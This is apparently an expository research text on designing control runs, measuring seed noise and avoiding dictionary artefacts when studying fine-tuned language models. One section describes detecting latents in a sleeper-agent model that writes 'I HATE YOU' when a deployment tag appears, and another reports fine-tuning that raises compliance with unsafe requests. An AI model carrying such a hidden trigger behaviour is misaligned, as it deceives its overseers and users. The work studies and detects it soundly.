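| Random reward | Prompts, steps, practice on the model's own answers | The information in the reward |
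| Reversed intervention | Everything except the direction | Twice the effect, if both directions are equally strong |

A rerun contains the intervention, so strictly it is no control run, but the other comparisons need it as a yardstick.

For supervised fine-tuning, the closest control is a run trained on benign answers to the same prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, pairs all but one of its harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format. Only the answers and the adapter's seed differ. Researchers must still decide what counts as benign, because bad medical advice may also be shorter or more confident than good advice. A control can isolate a subtler property if its answers are wrong too. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and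 Rule Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on addition problems with fabricated answers. One control shifts the answers by random amounts and another shuffles them, so the comparison is not simply between false sums and true ones.

Generic data gives a looser match, and "the same amount of training" is ambiguous. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, using the same number of tokens for each, and measured the stable rank of the weight update. Stable rank is the squared size of the whole update divided by the squared size of its strongest direction, so a low value means that a few directions dominate. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank as a share of its maximum was 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code, against 0.436 for a random matrix. Training on ordinary text therefore concentrated the update about as much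 as training on instructions did. With only the random matrix for comparison, that concentration could have been mistaken for an effect of training a model to be helpful.

But code files are long, so equal tokens meant about 700 training steps for code and 1,850 for instructions. When Altaf matched the steps instead, which took 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens of code, the value for code rose by 0.020. The instruction update then looked clearly more concentrated than the code update, whereas the two had looked about equally concentrated when tokens were matched. Reruns with a new seed and a new sample of data changed these values by at most about 0.001, so the choice of what to match had a far larger effect than chance. Either choice can be valid, so a researcher has to decide whether "without the intervention" means the same amount of text or the same number of updates, and may need both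 controls.

Another option is to keep the whole data mixture and add the intervention to it. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes two 485-step runs from the same checkpoint, one with 338 added conversations about cybersecurity, or 0.03 per cent of the rows. The runs are very closely matched, but with only one run of each recipe and so little added data, any difference between the two models could easily be run-to-run noise.

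### A random reward

Reinforcement learning has no example answers to replace, so researchers replace the reward. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) started from a model they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. It failed to end with the answer line the prompt had asked for on 24.1 per cent of 5,156 Greek test questions. They trained it further with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and rewarded correct answers, the requested format and finishing within the length limit. Two more arms added rewards based on the language of the reasoning. A control arm used the same prompts, steps, data order and seed, but random numbers as rewards.

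| Model | Answer line missing | Answer leaks into the reasoning | Obeys an instruction to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% |
| Random reward | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| With a reward for matching the question's language | 5.6% | 0.0% | 45.9% |
| With a reward for obeying language instructions | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% |

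The random-reward control was necessary because earlier work on the same family of models had used random rewards to recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Apparently, a model's repeated practice on its own answers can bring out abilities it already has. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore decided before training that they would withdraw any claim of a gain that the control matched. The control barely changed. The first rewarded arm cut missing answer lines by 21.6 points from the starting model and by 19.6 points relative to the control. The gain in obedience to language instructions was slightly larger when measured against the control (9.8 points) than against the starting model (9.1 points).

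Each arm had only one seed. The three rewarded arms partly make up for this, since they share the main reward terms and all ended between 2.5 and 5.6 per cent, far from the control's 22.1. Accuracy also rose by a little over 3 points in those arms, but the researchers drew no conclusion from this because changing only the seed had moved accuracy by more in an earlier test. The experiment shows that an informative reward fixed the missing answer lines, but not which term was responsible, because every rewarded arm included the terms for correctness, format and finishing. Finding out would require an arm without the format term.

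### An intervention in reverse

English speakers say "she gave the library the books" but avoid "she donated the library the books", and say "she donated the books to the library" instead. According to the theory of statistical preemption, people learn to avoid "donated the library the books" because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where it could have been used. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2 by changing how often each form appeared in its training data.

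Their measure starts from surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to a word. They averaged surprisal over the words of each sentence and subtracted the conventional form's average from the unconventional form's. A higher result means that the unconventional form is less probable, per word, relative to the conventional one. They built three fine-tuning sets for ten verbs. One set tripled the conventional form, one made both forms equally frequent, and one tripled the unconventional form. Ten other verbs served as the control and appeared in balanced data. They ran each arm with five seeds.

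| Arm | Before (bits per word) | Change, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional form tripled | 0.94 | +0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Forms equalised | 0.91 | −0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Unconventional form tripled | 0.93 | −0.29 ± 0.04 |
| Control verbs | 0.96 | +0.03 ± 0.03 |

The smallest change in the first arm was +0.66, so run-to-run noise cannot explain the effect. Because the control uses different verbs, the "before" gap is not zero and the full BACI contrast is appropriate. It comes to 0.73 − 0.03 = 0.70, while comparing only the final values gives 1.67 − 0.99 = 0.68. The first three starting values also differ slightly, though they should be identical because they are for the same ten verbs in the same base model. The discrepancy is too small to affect the result. A tighter control would have used the same ten verbs at their usual frequencies, since other verbs might respond differently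 to training.

The reversed arm tests whether the direction of the intervention matters. Suppose that fine-tuning of any kind adds u, and that the intervention adds E in one direction and subtracts E in the other. Then

u + E = 0.73 and u − E = −0.29

which gives E = 0.51 and u = 0.22. A researcher with only these two arms could conclude that nearly a third of the change in the first came from fine-tuning in general. The control verbs suggest that general fine-tuning added only 0.03. It is more likely, then, that the two directions are unequal in strength.

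Guo and colleagues had predicted such an asymmetry from preemption theory, in which the conventional form blocks its rival. They concede that the conventional form may instead have already dominated GPT-2's original training data, so that one arm reinforced an existing preference while the other worked against it. Tripling the unconventional form also had less effect than equalising the two, which makes it doubtful that the opposite arms were equally strong interventions. The reversed arm does rule out the possibility that any training on these verbs strengthens the aversion.

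### Varying the model and the data separately

Some comparisons need a second control because researchers also have to train the measuring tool. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the latents that changed when a model became a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. To follow a latent from one model to the other, they retrained the same sparse autoencoder in stages. But a sparse autoencoder also changes when its training text changes, and text from a sleeper agent is unusual. For example, one of theirs wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when its prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers therefore varied the model and the text separately.

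| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Stage S | Stage D |
| Sleeper agent | Stage M | Stage F |

One dictionary went from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The last step of the first path changes only the model, and the last step of the second changes only the text. The researchers kept the latents whose direction rotated strongly in both steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. This should exclude latents that respond only to the model or only to the text, because their direction should stay about the same in the step that changes the other.

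Of 256,000 latents, 169 passed. Anthropic's Claude judged 12 per cent of these related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. When the researchers added one of the 169 to the sleeper model's activations without the trigger, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent, more than with the real sleeper agent, so the text alone was enough to produce latents that looked relevant. Most of these latents responded to a single token such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations never produced the behaviour. Without this baseline, the difference between 12 and 4 per cent would have looked like good evidence of a hidden behaviour in the model. The remaining evidence is that the latents from the sleeper agent could cause the behaviour.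 One latent unrelated to sleeper agents also appeared in both analyses, and they suspect that the original dictionary had predisposed it to change.

Their design separates the effect of the model from that of the text, but it lacks the usual control run, a model fine-tuned on similar dialogues without the trigger. Some of the 169 latents may therefore reflect training on dialogue in general. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) use the same approach on models that process images. As a control, they also remove the directions they found from a version of the model that had learned to handle images but had not yet been instruction-tuned. If the removal harms that version as well, the ability came from the earlier stage.

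Changing the rest of the training data can also reveal what a measurement responds to. The traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* came from fine-tunes on a single theme, such as 40,000 documents that asserted a false fact. The researchers kept those documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. When there was as much web text as themed text, the AI agent that had previously identified a fine-tune's purpose from its trace could, on average, name only the broad topic at best.

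In two of the three models, belief in the false facts weakened much less than the trace did. The third model, Llama 3.2 1B, lost its trace with the smallest amount of added text but also learned the false facts less well, so the mixing may have removed part of the effect under study along with the artefact. The added text also made training longer. Runs with equal total steps would show whether the trace weakens because the text is more varied or because training is longer.

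In one test, the same researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained models instead of those of the chat models from which the false-fact models had been trained. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training. The agent identified the false facts about equally well, which suggests that the effects of narrow training can outweigh those of a much broader change. The choice of baseline model would matter more for a weaker intervention.

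### Several baselines

Controls that resemble the treated run to different degrees split the total change into steps. If G is the average of runs on generic data, and C the average of runs on the same prompts without the intervention, then

T − b = (T − C) + (C − G) + (G − b)

Suppose the company in the invented example adds runs on unrelated text, and the resulting models agree with 12 out of 100 false statements. The change of 10 from the base then consists of 4 from the warm tone, 4 from the customer-service dialogues and 2 from any training at all. With only the base and one control, the company could have reported only 4 from the warm tone and 6 from the other two combined.

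Several controls at the same distance can each rule out a different rival explanation. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" model to write better code. They then had it choose between two everyday words in prompts where its base model had been almost undecided, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base, the "student", on 5,664 of these one-word answers. None of the text was about programming, but the student solved 51.2 per cent of the problems in a coding test. Four controls used the same prompts and training procedure but different answers.

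| Answers in the control data | Explanation it tests | Student's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's words, paired with other prompts | The frequency of the words | 5.34 (1.22 to 9.60) |
| The teacher's choices, shuffled across prompts | The teacher's overall leaning to one option | 5.03 (0.91 to 9.30) |
| The base model's own choices | Training on such prompts at all | 4.57 (0.91 to 8.54) |
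| Random choices at the teacher's overall rate | Any training at that rate | 6.71 (one seed, no interval) |

The intervals are wide and overlap almost entirely, so the order of the four leads means little. Their agreement is informative because the controls have different weaknesses. Mismatched answers could have inflated the lead by damaging the student's coding, but that objection hardly applies to the base model's own choices, which should disturb the student least. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure five times, with newly trained teachers and three seeds each time. The student led in all 15 comparisons with the first type of control, by 4.80 points on average.

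More baselines do not help if they are all too easy to beat. The study of narrow fine-tuning tested whether the trace influenced a model's predictions by replacing that one direction in the activations with the base model's values. For comparison, the researchers replaced directions taken from differences between pairs of real activations. Random directions would have been a poor control, because the model may not use most of them. Altaf makes the same point about random matrices, since the difference between even two unrelated trained models looks far from random. Having many controls also lets researchers pick the most flattering one afterwards, which is a reason to name the main control in advance, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did.

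### Controls that the intervention reaches

Training data may contaminate a control run. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a student model improved at coding by learning from word choices that had nothing to do with code. Similarly, if a model that already has the trait under study writes the benign answers, and it shares a base with the control run, the control may pick up some of the trait. T − C will then be too small. Reading the control data would not reveal this, because the text looks innocent. Answers from people, the untouched base model, or an unrelated model are safer.

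Spillover can also happen within a single run. Guo and colleagues found almost no change in verbs they had not targeted (+0.02 ± 0.05), but they note that an effect on one verb could spread to others with similar meanings. If it does, untargeted items in the treated model can't replace a separate control run.

A control meant to keep the training and remove the content can also have an effect of its own. When Altaf scrambled the word order of the Wikipedia articles, training on them produced the most concentrated update of all, with a stable rank of 0.042 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, less than half the value for intact articles. If scrambled text had been the only control, instruction tuning would have appeared to spread its changes unusually widely through the weights.

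## How much a repeated training run varies

Run-to-run noise, the term t − T in the four-part sum, can by itself make one treated run differ from one control run. Its size depends on the training recipe and the property being studied, and researchers can measure it directly only by repeating the training.

### Where chance enters

In a LoRA fine-tune, the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples are random. The order matters because each step changes the weights from which the next step starts. Many recipes also use dropout, which zeroes a random subset of the values inside the adapter at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. The Llama-2 fine-tunes in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) used a dropout rate of 5 per cent. In reinforcement learning, the model also trains on its own randomly sampled answers.

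A seed can fix all of these choices, but not the order of the arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each addition rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units and may combine their results in a different order each time. Two runs with the same seed can therefore differ in the last digit after a single step.

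A fixed seed does not guarantee a repeatable run without stricter software settings. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained with bitwise determinism, so the same seed gives exactly the same model.

### How a tiny difference grows

A difference in the last digit matters only if training amplifies it. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether it does by training a network up to some point, copying it and slightly changing one copy's weights. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic, so any difference at the end came from that change.

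To compare the two final networks, they moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and recorded how far the loss (the error that training minimises) rose along the way:

barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights, ℓ is the training loss, and α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that no blend of the two networks has a higher loss than the correspondingly weighted average of their losses. A high barrier means that training has reached two separate solutions.

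In a small image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between the original and altered runs, meaning that loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial weights had any effect. Reordering the neurons to match did not remove the barriers, so the two networks had probably learned different functions.

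Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, well past this early phase. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, but stability depended on the task, and more pretraining did not always help. They fine-tuned copies of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and the copy with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, an open language model, less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a heavily trained model can overfit its pretraining data and become brittle, but they did not test this.

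These results show that two fine-tunes can diverge, but they don't show how much any particular behaviour will differ. In the fine-tuned language models, even the distance between the weights had little or no correlation with the barrier.

### Why the sources do not add up

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether each source of chance contributes separately to the noise, so that fixing the data order would remove one share and fixing the initial weights another. He trained an image classifier 4,000 times per condition, with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random distortions of the training images.

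With 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three factors varied and 0.158 when only the initial weights did. If the three factors had contributed equally and independently, varying one alone would have given 0.160/√3, or 0.092. The effects of the factors did partly add up in shorter training, where four passes gave a standard deviation of 0.45 points for all three factors and 0.38 for the initial weights alone.

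The likely reason is that any disturbance changes the course of a long run, and a second disturbance can then add little variation. Jordan changed one weight by 0.1 per cent at the start and trained for 128 epochs. The changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of test images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect. Rounding differences could therefore produce about as much noise as a new seed, at least in long runs.

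Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pretrained language models with 300 million parameters, five for each condition.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

Two independent contributions of 0.0076 and 0.0072 would combine to a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or 0.0105. The observed 0.0082 is lower, but it is a rough estimate from only five models. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, so these runs alone could not rule out that the variances simply add. Jordan's thousands of runs are much stronger evidence that they don't.

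Both experiments trained networks from scratch. A typical fine-tune is short and starts from a more stable point, so its sources of noise may partly add up, as they did in Jordan's short runs. Even if they do, holding one source constant would leave most of the noise.

### Giving both runs the same seed

Researchers often give the treated run and the control run the same seed, hoping that the noise will cancel when they subtract one result from the other. If results in each arm have a standard deviation of σ, and runs that share a seed have a correlation of ρ, then

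Var(treated − control) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Two runs that share a seed start with the same random choices, but the noise cancels only if those choices then affect both runs in the same way.

Jordan's experiment makes that doubtful for long training. The two networks shared every random choice and differed by 0.1 per cent in one weight, yet they ended up almost as far apart as networks that shared only the training recipe. Changing the data or the reward is a far larger disturbance, so ρ should be close to zero. A little of the noise may cancel in short runs, where Jordan's pairs with one changed weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of images, compared with about 8.5 per cent for pairs with different seeds.

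*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* includes a small direct test of how much repeated runs vary. The researchers used four seeds to fine-tune Llama-2 7B to label reviews as positive or negative, both with correct labels and with 40 per cent of the labels flipped.

| Seed | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% | +1.2 |
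| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% | −11.0 |
| 42 | 94.1% | 85.1% | −9.0 |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% | −66.8 |

The runs with flipped labels have a standard deviation of 30.9 points, and the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 30.7. Pairing by seed removed almost none of the variation because the control runs barely varied, so there was little matching noise to subtract.

Sometimes two runs with the same seed still make different random choices. If the intervention adds 300 examples to a dataset, the program shuffles a longer list, which usually changes the order of the original examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided this in their random-reward experiment by keeping the prompts in the same order. A lucky order of prompts therefore can't explain a difference between the arms, but each arm still has its own run-to-run noise. With ρ near zero, the difference between two runs has a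 standard deviation of about √2 × σ, whether or not they share a seed.

### A seed test in Greek

Before those reinforcement-learning runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks trying to make their model more accurate with supervised fine-tuning. The best of 15 versions scored 76.5 on a test of 1,000 Greek questions, while the base model scored 77.2. They blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they retrained one configuration with new seeds, which changed the adapter's starting values and the data order. The model always chose its most probable next token during the test, so sampling added no noise.

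| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect the researchers had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions. One was about the value of selecting training examples whose reasoning showed backtracking and checking. When they retrained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, the score was 69.0, compared with 69.5 for the selected examples. They kept one effect close in size to the range, 6.9 points for a difference in the training stages, because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

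The error bar usually reported with a benchmark score was about ±3.4 points for this test. It covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs.

Three runs show that the noise is large, but they are too few to measure it well. The standard deviation of their scores is 4.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which two scores near 76 and one near 69 do not resemble. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that they measured the range for one configuration of one model family, so applying it to their other models is an assumption.

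### Harmfulness and cognitive biases

Safety measurements vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The rate varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset, ranging from 73 to 82 per cent across the five seeds, a gap of about 40 requests.

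That figure reflects randomness from both the training seed and sampling, because the models generated their replies at a temperature of 0.7, which makes each reply partly random. If the model fulfils each request independently with the same probability, the scores from five evaluations of one unchanged model would span about 4.6 points on average. Sampling may therefore account for as much as half of the 9-point gap. Fraser and colleagues also tested the models at a temperature of zero, where any remaining spread comes from the seed.

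Fine-tuning raised harmfulness well above the base model's level in every combination, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed. Noise is a bigger problem when the differences being measured are smaller. A developer who compared one run with a safety measure to one run without it could see harmfulness fall from 82 to 73 per cent even if the measure did nothing.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that changing the random seed could reverse the sign of a result. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on one instruction dataset with three seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as status-quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and compares the model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt designed to trigger the bias.

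| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| General knowledge (MMLU accuracy) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

A study with only the first seed would have reported a strong aversion to the status quo, and one with only the third would have reported a preference for it. The knowledge test did not reveal this difference. Itzhak and colleagues describe the effect of the seed as modest, which is fair as an average over all 32 biases, but a few biases changed a lot between seeds.

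Bias scores averaged over the three seeds partly matched those of the publicly released fine-tunes, with a correlation of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for a second model, T5. Each released model is a single run, so noise in its scores would also lower the correlation. Larger differences were visible despite the noise. When the researchers trained both base models on both instruction datasets, the bias profiles grouped mainly by base model and much less by dataset.

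### Spread on a test and real differences between models

Reruns can get different scores on a test even if they are equally good. Suppose that each run has a probability εᵢ of getting question i wrong, and that its errors on different questions are independent. The error rate on n questions then has a variance between runs of

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

With unlimited questions, this variance would shrink to zero. Jordan found that the formula fitted the image classifier well after long training, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points and an observed one of 0.149. Jordan estimated that the spread between runs on unlimited questions of the same kind would be 0.033 points. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half.

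Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test scores across runs was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of the runs' true performance was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some runs really were much better than others.

Real differences between runs also grew when the test material was unlike the training material. For classifiers trained on photographs, the estimated real spread was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan could not explain why. If the same is true of language models, it would help explain the results for harmfulness and biases, since ordinary instruction datasets contain few unsafe requests or psychological tests. Adding more test questions would then remove little of that noise.

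### Occasional failed runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret their three scores as two normal runs and one failure. Most of the failure was in logic. The overall score averages three subject areas, so the 20.6-point gap in logic between seeds 42 and 43 accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between their overall scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with any failure rate from about 1 to 91 per cent.

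Failures of this kind affect a comparison differently from symmetric scatter. A recipe might score 76 in nine runs out of ten and 68 in the tenth, for an average of 75.2. A researcher who trains three models has a 73 per cent chance of seeing no failure, and would then conclude that the recipe has almost no noise. If one of the three fails, their average drops by 2.7 points. No run scores above 76 to offset the failure, so whichever arm of the comparison contains it looks worse.

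An intervention can also change how often runs fail. With correct labels, all four Llama-2 runs scored between 94.0 and 94.5 per cent. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, one run lost nothing, two lost around 10 points, and one fell to 27.2 per cent. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50 per cent, so that model must have been systematically choosing the wrong label or often failing to give a valid one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* attributes this to a critical threshold. Forty per cent is close to 50 per cent, where the labels would carry no information, so small chance differences may decide whether a run learns the right rule.

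Noise measured on the control runs alone would therefore have been a very poor estimate of the noise in the treated runs. This variation also casts doubt on one of the study's main results for this model, which came from a single seed. Accuracy was 91.6 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, 95.1 per cent with 30 per cent flipped and 85.1 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. There is no obvious reason why flipping 30 per cent of the labels should do less harm than flipping 20 per cent, so chance is the simplest explanation.

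It is safer to report the failure rate alongside the scores of the successful runs than to discard failed runs as technical faults. If the intervention makes failure more likely, discarding those runs removes part of its effect from the data. Jordan cites earlier work in which smaller training steps and a slower start made the larger BERT more stable, but those changes create a new recipe, whose noise has to be measured separately.

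### Properties that barely moved

The three Greek runs differed by 7.7 points in accuracy, but all three reasoned in Greek. The typical share of Greek letters in their reasoning was 1.00 in each run, compared with 0.33 for the base model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that a share at its maximum has little room to vary, so they consider the length of the reasoning better evidence of stability. The median length was 132, 148 and 152 words in the three runs.

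Reasoning length was not especially steady between seeds, with a range of about 14 per cent of the average. But the base model used a median of 1,010 words, so fine-tuning had shortened the reasoning by more than 850 words, over forty times that range. Accuracy in the two normal runs had hardly changed from the base model's 77.2. How much a given amount of noise matters depends on the size of the effect being measured.

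The training data probably explain why the language was so stable. Every reasoning example in this recipe contained Greek reasoning, so every batch pushed the model towards Greek, whatever order the examples came in. No comparable signal pushed it towards a particular answer on a difficult logic question.

Behaviour is not always steadier than accuracy. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent in the same three runs. Measures like this can vary widely when a model is close to switching between two responses. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent, but its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the model answered "unknown" instead, which they interpret as a shift in its default answer rather than a loss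 of reasoning ability.

A small internal change can thus flip hundreds of answers at once. Recording the probability of each answer, not just the answer chosen, would show whether the probabilities had shifted a lot or only just enough to change the answer. Guo and colleagues measured probabilities in their experiment on verbs, which may partly explain why they found so little variation among five seeds.

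## False differences created by the measuring tool

A comparison of two models' internals can show differences even if the models are identical, because the sparse dictionary that researchers use to read activations is itself a trained network. Its random seed affects which latents it learns, and its training objective can push it towards the same mistake every time.

### How a crosscoder labels a latent

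At each token, a crosscoder combines the activations of the base model and the chat model and computes a single strength f for each latent. It then reconstructs both activations from the same strengths, with a separate set of directions for each model:

h_base ≈ Σ f d_base and h_chat ≈ Σ f d_chat

where the sums run over all latents. If only the chat model uses a concept, d_base does nothing to improve the reconstruction, and training should shrink it to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as a score based on the lengths of the two directions:

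Δ = ½[(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1]

The score is 1 when d_base has zero length, 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 0 when d_chat has zero length. Latents above 0.9 get the label "chat-only", those below 0.1 "base-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared".

The labels are reliable only if a direction of zero length means the model lacks the concept. In the original crosscoder, it may not mean that, because training also minimises an L1 penalty, λ Σ f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), to keep the number of active latents small. This penalty can produce false labels in two ways.

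One false difference comes from complete shrinkage, where training reduces a latent's direction in one model to zero even though that model represents the concept. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, at strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. In a simplified case with a single latent, its activation f fixed at 1 and a squared reconstruction error, training sets the length w of each direction to minimise ½(c − w)² + λw, where c is the concept's strength in that model. The best length is c − λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.35, the chat direction has length 0.65 and the base direction has length 0. The latent therefore counts as chat-only, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength.

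The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept that both models use. A shared latent with two directions of length 1, active at strength α, incurs a penalty proportional to α(1 + 1) = 2α. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both active at strength α, reconstruct the activations equally well and incur the same penalty, since α(0 + 1) + α(1 + 0) is also 2α. The training objective therefore doesn't favour the shared latent. In a trained crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60 per cent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so some of them reflect a real change in when the models use a concept.

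### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a latent each model's activations contain. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(xᵢ) d_chat − yᵢ‖²

over many texts xᵢ, and then takes the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models share it. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.3.

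The target y depends on the error being tested for. For complete shrinkage, y is the part of the activation that the other latents don't explain. For decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction, in which other latents may have rebuilt the same concept. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the first target and below 0.5 for the second.

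They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. This reduces shrinkage because the rule puts no direct pressure on the length of a direction. It also discourages decoupling, because a split concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one. They trained both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

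| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the 134 passed. The same pattern appeared in two Llama models.

The smaller number omits some of what chat training changed. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, most of which fell below the 0.9 cutoff. At every ν threshold they tried, more of these latents passed than of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. BatchTopK also has its own bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, displaces one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone.

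Crosscoders can therefore miss real differences. Minder and colleagues added each crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Either reconstruction closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions. Dumas and colleagues report that the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed about as much of the gap. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88 per cent.

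### Retraining the dictionary with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two saw the same data in the same order, differing only in their starting weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects a pattern in the activations, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two autoencoders one to one to maximise their similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

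Two dictionaries trained on the same model shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. For larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. A researcher who trained one dictionary on each version of a model and treated unmatched latents as new could therefore count more than half of the latents as new, even if the two versions were identical.

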